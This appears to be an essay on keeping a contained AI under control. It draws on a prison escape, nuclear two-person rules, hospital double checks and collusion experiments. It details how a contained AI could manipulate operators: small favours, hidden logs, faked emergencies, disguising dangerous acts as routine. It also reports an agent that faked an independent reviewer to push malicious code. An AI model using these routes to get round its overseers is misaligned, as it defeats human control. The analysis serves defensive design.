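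After the escape, Clinton got a new superintendent, new cameras and new security gates, and its staff were retrained. Officials also increased cell searches and closed the honour unit, as Prison Legal News reported in *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*. Yet in 2017 another civilian worker at Clinton had an improper relationship with a prisoner. BTPM (2018) reported that the Inspector General investigated again and found in August 2018, three years after the escape, that security lapses persisted.

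### How prisoners choose and win over staff

Matt and Sweat followed a familiar pattern. Worley, Marquart and Mullings (2003), in *Prison Guard Predators*, interviewed 32 "turners", prisoners whom officials had investigated for improper relationships with security officers. The researchers concluded that prisoners are very persistent in trying to start such relationships. They sorted the turners into three types, which Cooke and colleagues summarise. "Heartbreakers" court an employee, for instance through a touching game that tests her limits. "Hell-raisers" want to embarrass the prison and enjoy the notoriety. "Exploiters" look for vulnerable staff, give them presents or favours, then blackmail them for accepting.

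The study can't show how often such attempts work. Every turner in it had got far enough for officials to investigate him, so it leaves out prisoners whom staff refused immediately and those nobody caught. It is useful instead for its account of motives and methods.

Several anonymous prisoners have described the exploiter's method, which they call "downing a duck", in more detail. The prisoner first watches for an officer who overlooks small breaches. He asks for something trivial, such as a pen and paper, seeks the officer's advice and acts impressed by the answers. His friends may stage a fight so that he can protect the officer. The requests grow, and if the officer balks, the prisoner reminds him that the earlier favours could cost him his job. The prisoners may have embellished their accounts. Palmer's paint and Mitchell's early favours fit the first half of the method well, though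 Matt and Sweat may never have needed the threat.

Training warns staff about all this. Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen (2010) observe in *Preventing Fatal Attractions* that some prisoners get past the professional distance officers learn to keep. The training video at Clinton was called "Games Inmates Play". The Inspector General sensibly recommended more frequent training and firmer enforcement of the rules on contact, but an employee who has already done a few favours needs a safe way to admit them more than she needs further training.

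Contact time also seems to matter. In a 2009 US Department of Justice study cited by Cooke and colleagues, the staff with the most contact with prisoners attracted the most allegations of sexual abuse. Allegations per employee were highest among staff in food service, recreation, and education or vocational training. Mitchell's workshop was also a place where an employee and a small group of prisoners worked side by side for months. The allegations include cases in which the employee was the predator, so they are only a rough guide to manipulation by prisoners.

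### What a contained AI could copy

A contained AI could use most of Matt's method through text. It couldn't give an operator paintings, as Matt gave Palmer, but Matt also gave Palmer information about misconduct on the block, which presumably made Palmer's job easier. The laboratory keeps the AI because it produces useful information all day. An operator who gets credit for the AI's work stands to lose some of that credit if a supervisor cuts back the sessions.

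An operator's first favours to the AI might be keeping a session running past its limit or pasting in a document without asking anyone. Leaving an embarrassing exchange out of the log might be the equivalent of hiding the paint. After that, she could not fully report the AI's behaviour without also reporting her own.

People would also grow careless about routine checks in a laboratory. Someone who reads thousands of harmless transcripts is in much the same position as an officer walking past sleeping prisoners. An AI couldn't watch the corridor as Matt and Sweat did, but it could make a slightly odd request and see whether anyone mentioned it. A supervisor at Clinton could have tested the officers first by putting a dummy in a bed and waiting for someone to report it. Similarly, a laboratory can slip a known bad message into the transcripts to find out whether reviewers are reading them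 before an AI does.

Operator rotation would have prevented Palmer's eight years on one block, but a yearly change of staff would have come too late to stop Mitchell, whom Matt won over within nine months. Long-serving staff also needed continued vetting.

The laboratory has some advantages over the prison. Matt and Sweat did their own cutting and crawling, while a contained AI needs a person for every physical step. Mitchell and Matt could slip into an empty workshop, but a laboratory can record every word its AI exchanges with an operator. It can also reset the AI to erase its memory of those exchanges, though the operator would still remember any favours and might still feel loyal to it.

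The physical work also gave Clinton's officers more than 400 chances to catch Sweat. Releasing an AI might take one cable and a few seconds, with no physical preparations for anyone to discover. A laboratory would therefore have to detect the manipulation in the AI's conversations, before anyone acted on it.

The Clinton case can't settle whether romance would have worked through words alone. Matt was physically present, and sex was part of his hold on Mitchell. But she also described feeling special and imagining another life, and Sweat kept up his side of the affair partly through notes that he says he didn't mean.

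The escape also does not show what a more skilful manipulator could do. Matt and Sweat had ordinary human powers of persuasion, unlike the AI in the Oxford trials, and they had access to a limited number of employees, whereas copies of one AI could work on many operators at once. But the prisoners had the advantage of being able to watch staff. Offenders who had seduced several members of staff told the psychologist Anna Salter, whose work Cooke and colleagues describe, that they feigned disinterest while listening to officers' conversations for problems and hopes they could use. A contained AI has only what operators type and the material they give it, unless the laboratory also provides a microphone or a camera.

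## The two-person rule in nuclear weapons custody

Joyce Mitchell and Gene Palmer did most of their favours for the prisoners at Clinton when no colleague was watching. A two-person rule is meant to ensure that a colleague is always watching. The US armed forces have applied one to nuclear weapons for decades, and their published regulations specify many details that a laboratory would otherwise have to work out itself.

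The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task.

The U.S. Air Force calls this the two-person concept. Under its current instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something wrong. That is easier to defend than the stronger 2013 aim, which was to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" do so, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, an entry in an online archive on nuclear command.

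### Who counts as the second person

A commander must authorise each member of a two-person team, and a supervisor must verify that the member meets five conditions. The member must be certified under the personnel reliability programme, have completed training in nuclear weapons surety (safety, security and control), and be assigned to the task. The member must also know the task's surety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Because some of these conditions depend on the task, a mechanic may qualify as the second person for one job but not for another.

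The two-person rule disqualifies some pairs. Two people who hold only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance can't pair up with somebody inside. The U.S. Air Force also excludes people with "Sigma 14" access, an Energy Department category for information about how someone might detonate a weapon without authorization. This keeps the people who know most about defeating the safeguards from working beside the weapon. An AI would gain most from winning over the engineers who built its container, but a laboratory might be tempted to have them supervise it because they are the obvious candidates.

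Team members must watch for wrong acts, act immediately to prevent or stop any they see, and report them to a supervisor. If an unqualified person has to enter the area for a specific task, a full two-person team must escort him, and the escorts must be able to tell whether he is doing something he shouldn't.

In nuclear weapons custody, "incorrect" has a precise meaning. Crews must perform nuclear surety procedures exactly as written, so the second person can check a colleague's actions against a checklist. An operator talking to a contained AI has no checklist, and the sentence that begins a manipulation may look like any other. The rule therefore applies best to acts that a laboratory can specify in advance, such as connecting a cable, copying a file to a portable drive or extending a session. Nobody knows how to certify that a person can promptly detect manipulation in conversation, and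 the overconfidence of gatekeepers in the AI-box games suggests that people are poor judges of their own ability to do so.

### Zones, locks and keys

A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entrances and forbids signs outside that would identify them. Staff must report a violation if a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not he did. A team member may still use a lavatory inside the zone, as long as it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is.

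This standard is much easier to enforce than one that requires evidence of harm. Under a similar rule at Clinton, Mitchell's first trip alone with Matt to the adjoining workshop would have been reportable even without proof of a relationship, because Matt wouldn't have counted as a qualified second person.

When no team is present, locks enforce the two-person rule. One approved method is to store critical components in a reinforced vault or container inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance has either two padlocks that no one can open alone or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors report to a remote station that is always staffed.

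The Air Force has a more elaborate rule for maintenance at a missile launch control point. Once a crew has removed the critical components, one qualified person may watch a particular door alone, provided that two combination locks secure it and nobody knows both combinations. In one version, the watcher has one combination and the maintenance team has the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door and confirms the number with someone off site when applying the seal and when breaking it. The team receives its seals daily and can't keep spares on site, which makes it hard for anyone to break a seal and secretly replace it.

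Placing controls far apart can enforce a two-person rule. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) cites an account of the Titan II, a retired American missile that would launch only if its crew turned two keys at the same time. The switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

The regulations also let staff depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. A manipulator would look to this exception first. An AI that can't argue an operator out of the rule might instead persuade him that there is an emergency. The Department of Defense limits this danger by forbidding anyone to use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in an emergency. A laboratory could likewise let a lone operator cut the power or leave the building in a crisis, but never let one person alone connect the AI to anything.

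### Presence, approval and split control

A two-person rule can mean that a second person is present for an act, approves it beforehand, or holds part of what is needed to do it. These arrangements protect against different failures.

Presence means that the second person sees the act and can stop it. With a contained AI, two operators would read the same screen, and each could notice if the other skipped a step, mentioned a colleague's name or began doing the AI small favours. But the AI would then be addressing both operators, and if the second person stops paying attention, the act goes ahead without any sign that the check has failed.

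Approval means the second person must agree before the act, perhaps from another building. An operator who wants to run a script written by the AI would send a request to a colleague who has never spoken to it. The colleague is harder to charm, but knows only what the request contains. If the AI drafts the request, or the operator honestly repeats its reasons, the approver still gets the AI's argument second-hand. Approval also becomes a habit, and someone who grants forty routine requests a day may not read the next one closely, just as the officers at Clinton did not look closely at a shape under a blanket.

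Split control makes it impossible for one person to act alone. Each operator might hold half of a release code, or one of two keys to the cabinet containing the network port. Inattention is much less dangerous here, because an operator who does nothing keeps the container shut. One of Yudkowsky's proposed committee games relied on permission alone, so a single persuaded gatekeeper could have ignored the rule. Splitting the code would have made that physically impossible.

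Split control protects only the acts that the laboratory thought to lock. It won't stop an operator from memorising a useful-looking program or typing it into another computer. A laboratory would do best to reserve split control for release and for changes to the confinement, and to require a second person's approval or presence for the many smaller acts that it can't divide between two people.

### What a second person is worth

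Suppose an operator has a 0.05 probability of giving in to a particular attempt. If a second operator is equally fallible and fails independently, the probability that both give in is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so adding the second operator makes the attempt twenty times less likely to succeed.

That figure leaves out common-cause failure. Reliability engineers correct for it with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each person's failures comes from a cause that defeats both people at once and the rest occur independently. The chance that both fail is then

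βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.2, the common cause contributes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the independent failures contribute 0.04² = 0.0016. The total is 0.0116, so the second person reduces the risk about fourfold instead of twentyfold.

| Share of failures from a common cause (β) | Chance that both operators fail | Reduction compared with one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 20 times |
| 0.05 | 0.0048 | 10.5 times |
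| 0.2 | 0.0116 | 4.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.05 | None |

Adding a third operator hardly helps. If the common cause defeats all three, the chance of failure falls only from 0.0116 to 0.0101, and adding more people can't bring it below βp, which is 0.01. Halving β lowers the chance of failure to 0.007 with just two operators. The β of 0.2 used here is an illustration, since nobody has measured β for people reading a contained AI's messages. The closest measurements of second checkers come from hospitals and laboratory experiments.

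The comparison changes again when a patient adversary makes many attempts. An AI has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts against one operator with p = 0.05. It needs 60 attempts against a pair with β = 0.2, and 277 against a fully independent pair.

These figures assume that each attempt starts afresh, so the AI has to win over both people at once. But people who have given in once often don't recover their independence. After Palmer had hidden the paint for Matt, he had a reason to go on helping. If an operator who gives in stays won over, the AI can work on the two separately, and it needs only about 24 attempts on each to have an even chance of winning over both, even if their failures are independent. It would need 14 attempts against one person, so the second person adds only modest protection.

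The rule works much better if the second operator notices the first one's concessions and reports them before the AI has won over both operators. The reporting duty in the Air Force's instruction may therefore matter more to a laboratory than having a second operator present.

### One argument, two readers

In a laboratory, the AI's argument would be the most common reason for both operators to fail together. They read the same words on the same screen at the same moment. They have probably had the same training, they are tired from the same shift, and they answer to a manager who wants the same results. If the AI claims that people will die if they delay, and persuades one of them, it has a fair chance of persuading the other.

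The operators also influence each other. An undecided operator may take a colleague's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, while the colleague does the same. In 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq after failing to identify them properly. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes how the second pilot, who couldn't get a clear view, said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

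β would be lower if each operator read the exchange alone and recorded a decision before learning the other's. A form with a box for "I could not tell" might have been enough to show that the second pilot hadn't confirmed anything.

Giving the two operators different roles could lower it further. One talks to the AI, while the other sees only the requested action, not the AI's prose, and checks it against a list of permitted actions. The AI can't flatter or befriend someone it never addresses, particularly if it doesn't know who she is. Choosing the two from different teams, with different managers, would also mean they don't both lose credit when the work slows down.

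Separated operators may judge less well because each sees less. Suppose separation reduces β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, from 0.2 to 0.05 but doubles each person's failure rate from 0.05 to 0.1. The chance that both fail is then 0.014, slightly higher than the 0.0116 for two operators sitting together. The person who sees only the request therefore needs a decision that she can make from the request alone, such as whether a machine may have a network cable. She can't tell from the request whether the AI is being honest about why it wants one.

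### Minot and Malmstrom

The public record can't show how many wrong acts the rule has prevented, because an act that never happened leaves little trace. Even known violations are poorly catalogued, and Wellerstein listed them among the topics still missing from his entry. But two well-known American cases show how the rule can fail even when no one acts alone.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force was to retire them. All twelve were supposed to be unarmed, but six still carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next day. Nobody realised for about 36 hours that the warheads had left their bunker.

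Several groups had a chance to find the mistake. Air Force investigators found that the crew in the storage area hadn't inspected the missiles properly, that the crew towing them had started without making its own check, and that the control centre hadn't compared the missiles with its records. Before take-off, a member of the bomber's crew looked only at the side that carried the unarmed missiles.

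If each of these four checks had an independent 5% chance of missing the warheads, all four would miss them once in 160,000 times. It is far more plausible that the failures had a common cause. Everyone believed the missiles were unarmed, so they treated the checks as a formality, and each group could assume the one before had done its check. The same belief kept people from applying the two-person rule, because the rule covers nuclear weapons and nobody thought they were handling any.

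A contained AI could get around a two-person rule by making a dangerous act look like one the rule doesn't cover. If a laboratory requires two people to release the AI but only one to install a routine update, the AI could try to persuade that person that a dangerous update is routine. A safer default is to require two people for anything that crosses the containment boundary, and to let staff handle an item alone only after they have proved it harmless.

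The failure at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana involved the people who make up the pairs. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers there had shared answers to their monthly proficiency test, some by text message. Investigators had discovered the cheating while investigating illegal drugs. The Air Force first said that 34 officers had either cheated or known and said nothing, and the number later rose to around half of the launch officers at the base. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, blamed a climate in which officers felt they had to score 100% on a test they could pass with 90%.

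Launch officers work in pairs, and the test was part of the evidence that each could recognise the other's mistakes. If both had copied from the same list, an error in it would have misled them both, and their perfect scores would have hidden the problem. That danger may have been small, since nearly all the launch officers passed when the Air Force retested them, and James insisted that the cheating hadn't compromised the safety of the weapons.

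The silence is more worrying, because the two-person rule relies on people reporting their colleagues, and dozens of officers who had gone through the reliability programme didn't. They wanted good scores and thought of the sharing as help between friends. None of them was disloyal or had been recruited by an enemy. Two operators might protect each other in the same way after one of them let a session run over, and an AI that noticed could exploit this without having organised it.

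### When more guards give less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons. One of the added guards may be a traitor who can defeat the whole system (common-mode error). Guards may make less effort because they expect others to do the work (social shirking). An organisation that feels better protected may take risks it would otherwise have avoided (overcompensation).

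Sagan illustrated shirking with assumed numbers, which Bunn (2004) examined in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In his example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, one guard stops 75% of attacks, two stop 84%, three stop 83% and four stop 76%. Six guards make no effort and stop none. With these numbers, two is the best size for the force, but the second guard adds only 9 points rather than the 19 he would add if working together did not make the guards less effective.

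Bunn objected that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness to 85% of its previous level, protection rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only to 95%, protection climbs to nearly 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. Bunn thought a gradual decline was more plausible than a collapse, since experienced organisations worldwide employ large guard forces.

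Sagan pointed out that a very small staff may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-man rule. But he warned that a site that expands in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, shorten the background checks on new ones and hold down pay. Interviews with guards at some American nuclear plants suggested that all of this had happened after 2001. A few years later, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can test whether his reasoning is consistent, but it can't measure how much real guards shirk.

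For a laboratory, the number of people authorised to release the AI matters as much as the number who must act together. Suppose that any two operators can release the AI together, and that over a year it wins over each operator independently with probability 0.05. With only two operators, the chance that it wins over both is 0.25%. With ten, the chance that it wins over at least two is 8.6%, which is higher than the 5% risk of giving one operator sole authority. The AI would still need the right two on duty together, but it could wait until the rota paired them. The Department of Defense's rule that as few people as possible should take part in any nuclear weapon operation seems sensible for the same reason. A laboratory can employ as many readers and reviewers as it likes, provided that very few of them hold half of a release code.

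Bunn wanted to settle the question with evidence from mock break-ins designed by people independent of the site's guard force. A laboratory could run an equivalent test with few resources. Managers could send staged requests to pairs of operators, some sitting together and some apart, and make a first estimate of β from how often both members approve a bad request.

### A second reviewer who did not exist

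The nuclear rules assume that the second person is real. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a Mythos 5 agent pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code and tried to invent a second person.

The agent was not contained. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the Institute had given it internet access and switched off the developer's misuse filters to measure how well it could solve a hacking exercise. The agent faced an ordinary approval rule, under which the project's maintainer had to approve the change.

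According to the Institute's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), one of the agent's false identities posed as another person who endorsed the change. The agent tried to fake the independence that makes a second reviewer useful. A published summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second opinion, so that the opinion "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

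Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had found the project while looking for ways to improve his CV, publicly warned that the change contained malware. Two accounts argued in detail that he was wrong, but he did not change his mind, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident. Agents took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and the Institute couldn't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

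A contained AI that can't open an account can still tell an operator that the night shift has already agreed, or offer to write up a colleague's supposed reasons for the request form. In nuclear custody, a commander has to authorise a team member and a supervisor has to verify their qualifications before they can serve as the second person. A laboratory similarly needs a list of named approvers and a way for them to confirm each decision with one another that doesn't pass through any channel the AI can write to.

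## Does a second person catch the error? Hospital double checks and collusion experiments

The public record of nuclear custody contains too few failures to show how often a second person catches a mistake. Hospitals provide many more examples. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient, and one children's hospital may do this more than a thousand times a day. The mistakes are accidental, so these checks show how well a second person catches mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive either nurse.

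### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse rereads the doctor's order, calculates the dose and examines the syringe without knowing what her colleague concluded. In a primed check, the colleague gives her the answer first, perhaps by holding up the syringe and saying it contains five milligrams of morphine, so she only has to agree. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, warns of confirmation bias, in which people reading a label see what they expect to see.

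Even an independent check catches some errors better than others. If a nurse makes a slip in mental arithmetic, her colleague is unlikely to make the same one. ISMP Canada calls such errors endogenous, because they arise within one person's mind. Exogenous errors come from features of the task, such as a confusing display of decimal places, and both people will probably make them.

### What happens on the wards

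*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 13 studies it found that were published up to October 2018. Six measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. The reviewers rated three of the 13 as good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only compliance. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

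Some of the favourable results came from poor measurement. In a trial of insulin injections, researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the double-checking group and from patients' records in the other group. That would make double-checking look better even if it prevented no errors, because nurses don't report every error.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on wards for elderly patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports that the trial's investigators recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without, but doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. At those rates, nurses had to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one recorded error. A laboratory might still value a 29% reduction in errors if a single error could release an AI. But the trial relied partly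 on voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors.

Direct observation gives a much higher count. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers recorded how the nurses prepared and gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked then compared those records with the patients' charts.

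Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and a flow chart explained how to do one. Nurses nearly always found a second person, as the rule required, but they checked only 36 doses (1%) independently. They did a primed check for 3,296 doses (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 231.

The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. They counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing, and most of the errors had little potential for harm. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Westbrook concludes that double-checking as nurses practise it has no safety benefit.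 This slightly overstates the result, because the interval is compatible with a moderate benefit. The study also had only 36 independent checks, too few to judge what such checks would achieve.

Double checks did better when nurses chose to do them. For another 1,577 doses, such as creams and vitamins, the policy let nurses decide. They asked for a second check on about a quarter of these, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses that were double-checked. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, which suggests they asked when they felt unsure. An operator could likewise call a colleague whenever something the AI wrote worried her. But successful manipulation would leave her feeling sure, so a laboratory can't depend on her to ask.

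A second operator can't check everything either. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, checking fifty messages a day would take a second operator more than five hours.

Some hospitals have stopped requiring the checks. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a paediatric intensive care unit that dropped mandatory independent double checks for most drugs, and found no difference in error rates or harm after the change. Such before-and-after comparisons can miss the effects of other changes on the ward, and they are poor at detecting a rise in very rare disasters, which a laboratory would worry about most.

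The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety body, still defends independent double checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, it accepts that Koyama and colleagues found a lack of good studies, but argues that hospitals should keep using the checks judiciously. Westbrook would also let nurses ask for a second check when they judge it necessary, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a rule should require one.

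### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can count exactly how many errors a double check misses in a simulation, because they plant the errors themselves, which they can't do by observing a real ward. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to treat a simulated patient with either a drug that required a double check or one that didn't. The scenario included a wrong dose and a wrong drug. The wrong dose was noticed by 2 of 22 pairs in the single-check group and 7 of 21 in the double-check group. Everyone in the double-check group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check group.

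These results probably overstate the benefit of the double check. If two nurses each have a 9% chance of catching a wrong dose and work independently, at least one will catch it about 17% of the time. The double-check group caught it 33% of the time. The numbers are small enough that luck could explain the gap, but the groups also handled different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin, which nurses may treat with special care even when no rule requires a double check, while the others gave midazolam, a sedative.

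Westbrook's team published a larger simulation trial in March 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each nurse took part in both single checks and strictly independent double checks, in random order, on sets of drugs that contained errors. The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

| Trial | Errors detected with one checker | Errors detected with two |
|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
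| Douglass and colleagues, wrong drug | 54% | 100% |
| Westbrook's team, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Westbrook's team, nurses with at least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Westbrook's team, nurses with less experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The fall among less experienced nurses could be due to chance, but there was clearly no large gain. Checking independently therefore helped experienced nurses but had no measurable effect on less experienced ones, and it took about five extra minutes for each set of drugs. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they couldn't do such checks on a busy ward.

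The trial also gives a rough estimate of how much two checkers' failures overlap. Single nurses missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses failed independently, both would miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22.3%. Under the common-cause formula for two operators, the shared fraction of failures, β, is therefore about 0.6, three times the illustrative value of 0.2. For pairs of experienced nurses, it is about 0.3. These estimates are crude because the formula assumes that people try equally hard alone and in pairs, and some of these nurses evidently didn't. Still, a laboratory planning a two-person rule would be rash to assume a β much below 0.3 for people who check the same material in the same room.

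An average detection rate is also a poor guide to how a pair would fare against an adversarial AI, because the AI can choose what to attempt, while nurses make their errors by accident. The double-check group in Douglass and colleagues' trial caught every wrong drug but missed two-thirds of the wrong doses. An adversarial AI that had discovered a similar weakness in its operators would make only the right kind of request with one detail changed, as in a wrong dose of the right drug.

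### Why two people miss what one might catch

The shirking that Sagan feared among guards also occurs among people who check each other's work. Psychologists call it social loafing and trace it partly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible for a shared result. Both can affect conscientious people who don't realise they are relying on each other.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who had a partner, while all of them also did other work. Partners who expected only their team's performance to be evaluated made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' findings were combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people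 working alone, and in that case the second person did help.

A laboratory that tests pairs of operators with staged bad requests should therefore score each operator separately and tell them so. If it scored only the pair, each operator could rely on the other.

Loafing also appeared in Westbrook's trial, where both nurses were supposed to work separately. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They may have relaxed simply because they knew someone else would look later. Two operators who read an exchange in different rooms would have the same temptation.

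Deference can do more damage, because it can lead someone to drop a concern she has already raised. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, some nurses in the double-check group voiced a concern and their partners wrongly reassured them or hurried them along. Those nurses might have caught the error alone. Junior nurses may also hesitate to correct a senior colleague. In a laboratory, if an operator has a doubt, the pair should therefore stop until someone outside the pair has looked at it, even if her partner thinks the doubt is unfounded.

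People do less of a double check when it becomes routine. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving strong painkillers, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. A signature on a form would not reveal the skipped items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, points out that a record of a completed check doesn't show that nurses checked independently or with much thought. The review lists interruptions, high workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the barriers to double-checking.

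Double checks work even less well in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have intercepted at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses reviewed the incorrect step together and didn't recognise the mistake. By making a request seem urgent, an AI could put two operators under similar pressure.

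Better instructions help with some errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a past simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to look for drugs meant for a different patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. For a second operator, "Read the number on the cable and compare it with the permitted list" is a better instruction than "Check that this is safe" because it tells her what to do.

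### When partners lie together

In all these studies, both people wanted to find the error. But an operator who has begun doing the AI favours wants her colleague not to notice, or to join in. Behavioural economists and psychologists have studied what happens when two people can profit from the same lie.

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people play a dice game. Player A rolls a die in private and reports a number to player B, who then does the same. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount in euros, so two sixes earn them €6 each. If the numbers differ, neither player receives anything. One experiment had 280 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *When Cooperation Leads to Corruption*.

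Only the player sees each roll, so the researchers can't catch any particular liar, but they can compare the reports with chance. Honest pairs would match in one round out of six, or about 17% of the time. Weisel and Shalvi put the share of reported matches 489% higher than that, which taken literally means 98% of rounds. If they meant 489% *of* the honest rate, the share was about 82%. Either way, most of the reported matches must have been false.

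People were already fairly dishonest on their own, but pairs who both profited reported 48% more matches than individuals who rolled and reported both numbers alone, and 96% more than people whose lies benefited only the other player. Even that last group reported matches at least two and a half times as often as honest reporting would produce, so some people lied for a partner without gaining anything.

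A partner can make honesty or dishonesty easier. Weisel and Shalvi acknowledge that working together might have made the players more honest, because a partner can observe what someone does and hold them to account. In this game the partner could do neither, since she never saw the roll and earned more if the lie succeeded. Each player could also see the lie as a favour to the other. The launch officers at Malmstrom who shared test answers were in a similar position.

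The game differs greatly from a decision to release an AI, because the players' lies cost the experimenters only a few euros and hurt nobody else. Few operators would knowingly endanger the public for so little money. But the game is a fairly good model of the small breaches that might come first. For example, if two operators cover for each other after a session runs too long, their matching log entries are more believable than a single false entry would be.

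A laboratory can change those incentives. The second operator shouldn't receive credit for the AI's output or lose time when she refuses a request. She should be able to see the act itself, and an automatic record should capture details such as the length of a session, so that the operators' agreement is never the only evidence. Preventing the two from becoming close may also help, although the dice game doesn't test that.

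### A slip, a persuaded colleague and a persuaded pair

A second operator is worth having to catch ordinary slips, such as a cable plugged into the wrong socket, if she checks independently. Westbrook's simulation suggests that she would reduce missed errors by about a third, and she might do better if the staff are experienced and the checklist is specific. If her colleague tells her beforehand what she will find, the results from the Sydney wards give little reason to expect any benefit.

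When the AI has persuaded one operator, the second is still useful because she doesn't yet share his belief. But he now has a reason to prime her, and he can do it much more thoroughly than a nurse does during a double check. He will explain why the request is safe, answer her doubts and perhaps remind her that he has worked with the system for longer. He can do all this honestly. The hospital trials probably overstate how well she would do here, since nurses don't usually try to persuade the person checking their work that a mistake is correct. Her best protection is to decide before he explains.

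An AI that addresses both operators is the hardest case for the rule, because its argument is an exogenous cause in ISMP Canada's sense, like a misleading label. No hospital study measures how much protection a double check still gives when someone has designed the label to mislead the people checking it. Here β could be well above the 0.6 from Westbrook's trial, in which nobody was trying to make the nurses fail.

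Two persuaded operators may be more dangerous than one. Both have a reason to keep quiet about earlier breaches, and a supervisor who sees two signatures has less reason to look closely.

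## Operator rotation: the bribery experiments

Rotation ends an operator's relationship with the AI on a fixed date, which adding a second operator does not do. Governments use rotation against bribery, which also often depends on relationships. In 1998 Germany's interior ministry ordered federal agencies to rotate employees every five years in posts especially open to corruption, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, an evidence review by the anti-corruption research centre U4.

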